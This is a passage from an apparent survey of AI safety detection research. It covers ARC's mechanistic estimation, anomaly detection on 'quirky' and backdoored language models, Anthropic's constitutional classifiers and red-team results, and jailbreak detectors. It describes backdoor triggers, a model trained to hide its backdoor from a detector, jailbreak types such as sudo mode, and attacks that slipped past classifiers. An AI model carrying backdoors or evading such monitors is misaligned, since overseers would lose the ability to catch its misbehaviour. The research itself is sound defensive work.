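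The central conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the *matching sampling principle*, is that a "mechanistic" estimate of a computation's average output can always be at least as good as one from random sampling. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but ARC researcher Michael Winer explains it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* as never assuming that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule also applies to a model's parts, so a correlation between two neurons in a sample does not count as knowledge of how they are related. Mahalanobis distance fails this standard because it relies on such correlations.

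Suppose a single artificial neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the input follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula gives the average output as 0.399, whereas an estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. ARC's method for larger networks, *cumulant propagation*, starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's statistics, such as means and variances, from those of the layer before.

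*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that this approach beats sampling on wide networks with random weights, without running the network. Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to several other problems, again with random structures and no learned parameters. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invites the public to estimate the average output of random networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, for prizes totaling at least $100,000. None of these results yet bears directly on deception, because a network with random weights has no goals and has learned nothing.

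In December 2026, ARC reported a counterexample to its conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do strictly better than sampling, by a small margin. If the conjecture had been true, ARC might have been able to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal property and let AI systems search for estimators that have it. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found in a joint project with ARC. The researchers say it only slightly lowers their confidence in the matching sampling principle and in the agenda as a whole. They spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now call this a strategic mistake, because AI systems were likely to become able to settle such a formal problem soon anyway. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

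Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes explanations would help developers train models according to the causes of their behavior, but says ARC has spent little time on this use recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

Winer lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan and says that it is mostly on hold. He writes that MAD, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way. But he cannot say how it would work, and nobody has formulated a well-defined mathematical conjecture about when a model does well for the wrong reasons. Researchers outside ARC have also taken up that task, and *MAD Agenda* aims to propose concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count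 as progress.

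## Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection

A test of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) needs a model that can reach the same answer by two different processes, and a record of which one it used. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models by fine-tuning them to answer correctly when a prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later made the test harder and tried many more detectors on it.

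### Alice's answers and Bob's

Each of the 12 datasets contains questions with two possible answers, and Bob has a different rule for each dataset. Half of the datasets are:

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | Which questions count as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Raise the first digit of the true sum by one, so that 12 + 14 = 36 | Those with large numbers |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | Those about small cities |
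| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is east of Greenwich | Those about small cities |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words | Those that other language models find hard |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Check only whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" | Those that other language models find hard |
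| Science | Is this answer correct? | Yes, if the answer appears in the accompanying passage | Those that other language models find hard |

Bob's population rule often gives the right answer. It does for Mumbai, because India is one of the ten most populous countries. In such cases nobody could tell Bob from Alice by the answer alone, which makes these models suitable for testing MAD.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. The trusted set came from the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice named in the prompt. The detector then had to separate Bob's prompts from Alice's among the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but need to know whether to trust its answers to hard ones. The detector works in three steps:

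1. For each layer, train a linear probe on Alice's easy questions to predict the correct answer from the activations.
2. For each question, join the outputs of all the probes into one list of numbers.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of these lists over Alice's easy questions, and score each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

The detector is trained without examples of Bob. With the best probes, its AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 datasets. One of these probe types reached at least 0.99 on eight datasets and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where fine-tuning had produced little difference between Alice's answers and Bob's.

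These figures don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use. The AUROC compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so it can stay high even if both score far above anything in the trusted set. A detector calibrated on easy questions might then flag most hard ones, whether the prompt named Alice or Bob. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it difficult to choose a threshold. EleutherAI later plotted the activations for the population task and found that, in a middle layer, Alice's hard questions lay well apart from her easy ones.

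A detector could also succeed on the test just by checking whether the word "Alice" was missing, because every trusted prompt contained it and none of Bob's prompts did.

### EleutherAI's harder version

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like names that call for correct answers and 16 Bob-like names that call for the faulty rule. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 32 names. The trusted set used only four of the Alice-like names, again with the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, all new to the detector, with the hardest quarter. On Mistral, this setup made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

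Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of features:

- **Activations.** They used these directly and also after processing by a sparse autoencoder or a *normalizing flow*, a network that maps a complicated distribution onto a simple one.
- **Attribution.** For each attention head, they estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head produced its average output instead of its actual one. These numbers describe what the parts of the model contribute to an answer, which brings them closer to the idea of a mechanism.
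- **Probe shift.** They trained a probe to predict the model's answer from a middle layer and estimated how much the same replacements would disturb it.
- **Signs of error.** They tried a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, a variation on Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents. They also measured how easily a suggestion in the prompt changed the model's answer.

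Mahalanobis distance and Local Outlier Factor converted the features into scores. For the sparse autoencoder, another score counted the active features that had never been active on the trusted set. All these methods can score a case as soon as it arrives.

Other methods need all the unlabeled test cases before they can score any of them. The most successful, *quantum entropy*, first rescales the data so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction. If the test cases then vary much more in one direction than in the others, that direction probably reflects something new. The score combines a case's overall distance from the trusted mean with its distance along that direction.

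This works for the same reason as Scott and Blanchard's method of comparing normal data with an unlabeled mixture. Bob follows one rule throughout a task, so his cases tend to shift the activations in the same direction, and the shift becomes detectable in a large batch. But the batch has to contain enough of his cases, and in this test they were common. EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a different type. Analyzing a batch can help developers find and correct recurring faults, but it happens too late to stop a single disastrous action.

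### Results by task

The table compares Local Outlier Factor on activations, which scores each case as it arrives, with quantum entropy on activations, which uses all the test data. An asterisk marks tasks on which the model had not properly learned Bob's rule.

| AUROC | Mistral, on arrival | Mistral, all test data | Llama, on arrival | Llama, all test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
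| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58* | 0.62* |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Inference | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56* | 0.57* |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57* | 0.39* |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.936 | 0.762 | 0.791 |

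When detectors could use all the test data, the best average score was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. When they had to judge each case as it arrived, the best averages were 0.852 on Mistral, using probe shift, and 0.762 on Llama. The misconception probe averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, and the test of how easily the answer changed did no better than chance.

Detection was almost perfect in arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere, a difference the averages don't show. Llama's average is also lower than it should be, because it includes three tasks on which there was little or no misbehavior to detect. Without them, it rises from 0.791 to 0.90. But detection was still close to chance on the population task, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule for it.

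The science task shows how benign novelty can cause a detector to fail. Over 99% of its easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of its hard ones had the answer "false", so the trusted set contained almost no answers like the ones Alice gave in the test. The population task was just as imbalanced, yet detectors did very well on it with Mistral, so the imbalance alone does not explain the failure on Llama.

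Some of the successes are also doubtful. On modular addition, detectors were perfect on Mistral although the model had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob. They may have picked up the model's internal distinction between two kinds of name, not a difference in how it calculated. Quantum entropy on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, almost as high as the 0.96 where they would differ. A detector that recognized abnormal reasoning should score well on both kinds of question, but so should one that recognized only which kind of name was in the prompt.

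### Why different detectors failed on the same tasks

Most of the detectors measure much the same thing. When Johnston and colleagues compared AUROCs across tasks and layers, those for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for Local Outlier Factor. The correlation with the count of new sparse features was 0.99. Performance depended mainly on how far Bob's activations lay from Alice's, measured by

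S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where the μs are the average activations for each kind of prompt and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, apart from those on the science task.

A simple model suggests why performance changes so much between these values. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and Bob's differ from Alice's only by a shift in the average. At S = 0.01, the shift is 6.4 standard deviations, so a linear probe trained on examples of both could separate them almost perfectly, but Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.63, for the same reason it did badly in the 100-dimensional worked example. At S = 0.1, the shift is about 20 standard deviations and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance exceeds 0.99. Real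 activations are less evenly spread, so these figures are only illustrative.

Attribution gave a somewhat different signal, with a correlation of 0.60. On the inference task with Mistral, Local Outlier Factor had an AUROC of 0.96 with attribution and 0.51 with activations. But attribution was usually worse on other tasks, and simply combining the two did not improve the average. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. This fits Erik Jenner's expectation that simple methods would be strong baselines.

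The part of the model that switches between the two rules may be small. When EleutherAI replaced activations from Alice's prompts with those from matching Bob prompts, a single connection between the last two layers of Mistral appeared to play a large role in several tasks. Finding this connection required examples of Bob's prompts, which a one-class detector doesn't have.

Llama was generally more accurate than Mistral, but its activations separated Alice from Bob less clearly. Two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve. Even so, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect. Sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows had not helped, and the group put its work on mechanistic anomaly detection aside.

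In these experiments, nobody tried to hide the difference between Alice and Bob. But someone who trains a model can make its activations look normal while it misbehaves, so good results on unconcealed anomalies do not show that an activation-based detector would withstand an adversary.

### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations and test whether trusted examples can account for a new output. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a small change to the model's weights that makes one less likely should tend to make the other less likely too. The method measures this with the *loss*, which is high when the model considers an output unlikely:

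1. Record the model's own output for each trusted example and each new case. Nobody has to know the correct answer.
2. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines random noise, a small step that lowers the loss on a separate set of clean examples, and a pull back toward the original weights. The altered model therefore stays close to the original.
3. Measure how likely the altered model considers each recorded output, and write down the loss.
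4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,000 to 2,000 times, so that every output has a long series of losses.
5. Correlate the new case's series with that of each trusted example and average the results. Raise an alarm if the average is too low.

For images, one version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, because a normal picture of a plane only needs to behave like other pictures of planes.

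Let z be a trusted example, x a new case, and ℓ the loss on a recorded output when the weights are w. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the two losses is approximately

Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

The gradient ∇ℓ is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the trusted data, and I is the identity matrix. The settings β and γ control how strongly the procedure favors weights that work well on clean data and weights near the original ones. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives the correlation.

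H is large in *sharp* directions, where a small change in the weights greatly harms normal behavior, and close to zero in *flat* directions, where it does almost no harm. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely mainly on flat directions. If it relied on sharp ones, installing it would make the model worse at its ordinary task, and routine testing would probably reveal this. Normal outputs depend more on sharp directions, so the losses on normal outputs should have little correlation with the losses on anomalous ones.

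For example, suppose a model has one sharp direction, where the random changes have a variance of 1, and one flat direction, where they have a variance of 4. A trusted example has the gradient (2, 0), a normal new case has (2, 0.5), and a triggered case has (0.2, 3). The trusted example's loss changes have a correlation of 0.89 with the normal case's but only 0.03 with the triggered case's, which come mostly from the flat direction, where the trusted example's gradient is zero.

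Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H in full. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for normal cases, while triggered cases needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. A ratio derived from these quantities must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and it was 1.15, a narrow margin. The derivation also requires an H without completely flat directions, which real networks have. Keenan and colleagues therefore present the argument as geometric intuition for large models.

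The argument also doesn't fully account for benign novelty. A harmless skill that never appears in the trusted set, such as writing in Finnish, may depend on weights that could change without affecting the trusted loss, and these weights would count as flat. The experiments suggest that this happens in practice, since functional attribution detected unfamiliar but harmless images with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94, depending on the version and the dataset. Keenan and colleagues count this as evidence that the method is general, but for an operator looking for misbehavior, these detections would be false alarms.

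### Results and costs of functional attribution

The main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. It covered seven attacks and four datasets, in 25 combinations, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The benchmark rates a defense by

(1 + reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy on clean images) / 2,

so a defense that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version of functional attribution that judges cases on arrival averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of the other defenses. If every attack succeeded and the model never erred on clean images, a detector with a TPR of 91% and an FPR of 5% would score 0.93.

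Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold for each detector that gave it the highest rating on the test. This is fair to the competing detectors, but an operator without triggered examples could not choose thresholds this way. Functional attribution's advantage was smaller when attackers poisoned less of the data. At 0.1% poisoning, it averaged 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59, so neither did much better than no defense.

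Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test on language models. The backdoors made the model reply with a fixed hostile sentence. The trigger was either a tag in the prompt or, in a harder version, a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Keenan and colleagues also trained one model to conceal its backdoor from detection by Mahalanobis distance.

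| AUROC | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User's occupation, Gemma 2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Tag with concealment, Gemma 2 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The difference on the last two backdoors is striking, but the test included only triggered prompts to which the model gave the hostile reply, so a simple text search would also have caught them all. MAD is meant to detect abnormal outputs that look normal. The concealment result is also limited, because the model had learned to fool a different detector, and Keenan and colleagues did not try to train a model to fool functional attribution.

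A test of functional attribution on a quirky model that judged sums as true or false came closer to the purpose of MAD. The method separated Bob from Alice perfectly when it could use all the test cases together. But the only names were Alice and Bob, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Activation-based detectors also did almost perfectly on addition in EleutherAI's harder setup, so it is still unknown whether functional attribution would help on the sentiment or population tasks, where those detectors struggled.

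The method needs relatively few trusted examples. On one image backdoor, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. It also tolerates some contamination. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.97–1.00 to 0.88–0.93, depending on the version.

The main cost is computing time, since every case has to pass through hundreds or thousands of slightly different models:

| Time per case on one H100 processor | Simpler detector | Functional attribution |
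|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.003 seconds (STRIP) | 0.12 seconds |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | About 0.1 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | – | 26 seconds |

Using 250 altered models instead of 2,000 cuts the time for images to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of performance. For language models, Keenan and colleagues suggest running a lightweight activation-based detector with a low threshold first and applying functional attribution only to the cases it flags. This would make the system practical to run, but it would miss any attack that evaded the first detector.

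### How well planted behavior represents real misbehavior

Researchers use quirks and backdoors because they cannot reliably obtain models that deceive people on their own. Detecting planted behavior can also serve as a minimum requirement, since a detector that misses Bob's crude rules will probably miss subtler misbehavior.

Success is harder to interpret because Bob has one fixed rule per task, which a word in the prompt switches on. A model that had learned to flatter its supervisors might do so to varying degrees in many situations, without any such switch. Johnston and colleagues note that their models use faulty rules but do not deceive anyone intentionally. They warn that performance on real tasks could differ systematically from their results and might fall to chance.

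The way researchers plant a behavior can also make it unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. The change in activations reveals the topic even on the first few words of random web text. For a model trained to love cats, the change translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". In tests on 33 models with planted behavior, an AI agent with access to these traces identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

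These traces appear on every kind of text, so both the trusted set and the test cases would contain them, and they do not necessarily inflate the results for Alice and Bob. But they show that narrow fine-tuning can change a model in ways that broader training may not, so it is risky to assume that natural misbehavior would look the same inside the model.

The bias can also go the other way, because damaged test models may make a method look worse than it would on a healthy model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two published collections of models with planted behavior and found that the training had damaged many of them. Models in one collection, Pando, kept on average about 86% of the original model's score on a test of ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was often distinguishable from the original's. In the other collection, the Model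 Organism Lottery, one model kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Among 19 models from the Lottery, a simple technique for reading activations revealed the planted behavior more easily in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model keeps its abilities and that its reasoning and activations still resemble those of the original. The published tests of quirky models do not include all of these checks.

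Competent misbehavior may be harder to detect than clumsy misbehavior. *TMT* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that control robots, notes that an attack that makes a robot repeatedly fail to grasp things differs visibly from normal operation. An attack that makes the robot pursue the wrong object can consist entirely of plausible movements. A legitimate task may also look unusual if it is unfamiliar.

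Jenner's version of MAD cannot detect when a model has followed the wrong mechanism from the start. Mallen and colleagues leave this case to future work. Quirky models cannot represent it because they use a truthful process to answer Alice's questions.

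## Detecting jailbreaks and harmful content in language models

A *jailbreak* is one or more prompts meant to get around a language model's safety training, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. A *universal jailbreak* gets the model to answer most harmful questions about a subject, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it. People regularly invent new kinds of jailbreaks, so they are a good test of whether a detector can catch novel failures.

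A detector can look for signs of an attack in the prompt or for harmful content in the whole conversation. Either can occur without the other, since a plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but isn't a jailbreak, and many jailbreaks fail to produce anything harmful.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with detectors trained on attacks, and a language model writes most of the training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts from a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules about what the protected model may and may not discuss. The rules might permit recipes for mustard, for example, and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many permitted and forbidden prompts and answers. Further steps translate these into other languages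 and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then fine-tunes another language model to classify the results.

As in outlier exposure, artificial examples stand in for real attacks. If a new danger arises, the company can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for an incident. But the rules describe harmful subjects rather than ways of disguising them, and the disguises in the training data come from known jailbreaks.

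The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks that later got past this design. In some of them, neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful on its own. Anthropic therefore switched to an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

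An exchange classifier takes a lot of compute because a second language model has to read everything. The January 2026 version uses less by screening all traffic with a linear probe on Claude's own activations, which Claude computes anyway. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from a small Claude model also reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

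Training such a probe poses a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to judge an answer as it appears. Suppose that two exchanges begin identically and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and weight the training loss at each position t by

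w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s),

where z_t is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A passage with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe pays almost no penalty for giving the opening a low score. In a harmless one, a single confident false alarm is costly, which suits a system where one flag stops the answer.

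### Tests by paid attackers

Anthropic paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for universal jailbreaks. Each had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

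| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

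Compute use clearly fell, but the improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the first and last systems in the table were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in favor of the last one would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no red-teamer found a jailbreak that got the last system to answer all eight questions in such detail. However, experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort.

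Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attacks from red-teamers whose conversations were not in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of the prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as the fine-tuned classifier and made somewhat different errors, so combining the two worked better than either alone. Holding out attackers is a stricter test than a random split, but it doesn't hold out types of attack, because different people often arrive at the same strategies.

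The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes any genuine attacks, so the system refused at most about one in 2,000 harmless requests. That limit is still 50 times the false-positive rate Axelsson considered necessary for intrusion detection. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such a weapon and the system caught them all, only 2% of refusals would be justified. But an unjustified refusal inconveniences one user, whereas each false alarm in Axelsson's example takes up a security officer's time.

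The average also doesn't show whose requests are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifier did. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to curb false positives. It continued to block work that could also be used to cause harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

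A month earlier, the company had added a classifier in response to a particular jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks this jailbreak, which had prompted US export controls, in over 99% of cases. This shows how quickly a company can add a known attack to its catalogue, but not whether its defenses would stop a new one.

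### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They used about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts from public collections. When they split the data at random into training and test sets, BERT caught 98.3% of the jailbreaks. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, they then removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data and tested on that type.

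| Type left out of training | Share caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | 96% | 0.99 |
| Superior model | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sudo mode | 100% | 1.00 |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | 92% | 0.99 |

These results are far better than Zaro's for unseen attacks on computer networks. One reason is that the held-out types resembled those in the training data. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking are all forms of what Hawkins and colleagues call privilege escalation, so when one was held out, two similar types remained in the training data. BERT missed a larger share of ethical appeal, the most distinct type, than of any other.

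The jailbreaks also mention OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, more often than ordinary prompts do, and they more often discuss ethics or the rules that the model should ignore. A classifier that learns this shared vocabulary can recognize many types of jailbreak at once, but an attacker who avoided it might be much harder to catch. The data also include no jailbreaks in other languages or made of random-looking characters.

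Labeling errors also make the test easier. Hawkins and colleagues labeled some jailbreaks by hand and assigned types to the rest with classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of the held-out type probably stayed in the training data under another label. They report no separate false-positive rate for the held-out tests. If ordinary prompts outnumbered jailbreaks in those tests as they did in the full data, the reported accuracy of 99% or more implies a false-positive rate of roughly 1%, which is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system refuses.

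### Distance from clusters of safe responses

Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich argue that no set of labeled examples will cover every future harm, so their detector learns from safe data alone. Its trusted set contains about 206,000 responses, including answers to mathematics and programming questions, harmless items from safety benchmarks, and refusals of known attacks. The simpler of its two variants works as follows:

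1. Record the model's activations in one layer at the last token of its response.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, trained on the safe responses, to convert these activations into 16,384 features. Only a small share of the features are active for any one response, typically about a hundred.
3. Sort the safe responses into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features, and compute the center of each.
4. Keep only the features that are active most often across the safe data, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model.
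5. For a new response, find the nearest center and add up the absolute differences from it over the features kept. Raise an alarm if the total is too high.

The clusters are meant to overcome the problem distance detectors have with high-dimensional data. Within a typical cluster of safe responses from Llama 3, only 22 directions account for 90% of the variation, so there is less noise to obscure an unusual response.

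The second variant learns which features matter in each cluster, and on most models it also adjusts the autoencoder to the cluster. It scores a response by the error in reconstructing the original activations this way. Both variants need the complete response, so they can keep it from the user but can't save the compute used to generate it. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting instead scores the prompt before the model starts to answer.

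The tests used three kinds of unsafe data: answers to harmful requests, hateful language, and responses to eight families of jailbreaks. The table shows results averaged over the three kinds for the five larger models, including results for a probe trained on labeled unsafe examples.

| | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, distance to center | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
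| AUROC, reconstruction | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, supervised probe | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Caught at an FPR of 5%, distance to center | 67.5% | 45.7% | 42.9% | 53.5% | 26.4% |
| Caught at an FPR of 5%, reconstruction | 68.5% | 45.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% | 64.2% |
| Caught at an FPR of 5%, supervised probe | 96.4% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC to the one-class detectors not assuming that the harms are known in advance. Their disadvantage is much larger at a false-positive rate of 5%, where they miss between 28% and 74% of unsafe responses, while the probe misses less than 10%.

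The comparison does not test novel failures, however, because Chen and colleagues almost certainly trained the probe on the same three benchmarks they tested it on, since they list no other unsafe data. They did not train a probe on two of the benchmarks and test it on the third, which would have shown how much of its advantage remains when the harm is new.

The one-class detectors also depended partly on unsafe data, because Chen and colleagues chose the settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The best settings differed greatly between models. With 100 clusters, keeping 200 features instead of 50 raised the AUROC from 0.38 to 0.92 on Qwen3 but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.55 on Gemma 4. An operator with only safe data could not discover which setting worked better. Sparse features were also not essential, since an ordinary mixture of Gaussians on the raw activations had an average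 AUROC of 0.903 over the five models, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the two new variants.

### Unfamiliar harmless text

The distance variant's low AUROC on unfamiliar harmless text, between 0.27 and 0.75, comes from a test with two kinds of text missing from the trusted set: everyday situations with a choice of endings, and ordinary requests for help from an AI assistant. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses, the detector flagged between 12% and 83% of the new harmless ones on the five larger models. Many of these false alarms would fall on requests that an assistant is meant to answer.

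Part of the problem is that a single threshold does not suit every cluster. On Llama 3, 98 clusters had enough data to judge. In 71 of them, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate was above every safe score, so the detector raised no false alarms. In 7 others, it was below the median safe score, so the detector flagged most of the safe cases.

The correction that Chen and colleagues propose fits a separate scale and offset for each cluster:

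g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c,

where s(x) is the original score and c is the cluster nearest to x. They choose a_c and b_c so that g separates labeled unsafe responses from harmless ones, and they keep both numbers close to a common value in clusters with few labels. If unsafe responses in a cluster lie closer to the center than safe ones, a_c can become negative and reverse the ranking.

Labeling 1% of the unsafe and new harmless data, or about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones, raised the AUROC of both variants to at least 0.96. The distance variant then flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text. With only about ten labeled examples of each kind, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89.

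On each model, half of all the unsafe responses fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell in one to three other clusters. The correction relies on this separation, so the calibrated detector is partly a catalogue.

The detector failed completely against a published adaptive jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to the smallest model, and the uncorrected distance variant flagged none of them. The attack was designed to overcome the model's refusals, not to avoid the detector. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that their method resists determined attackers, and they advise against using it in place of supervised systems.

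### Calibration on real users' prompts

Most published false-positive rates come from tidy collections of instructions, which differ from what people type into a chatbot. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters for four detectors that use a model's internal signals. They focused on Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

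MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half of them plainly harmful requests. In each layer of the model, it ranks the references by how close their activations are to the new prompt's and computes the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones:

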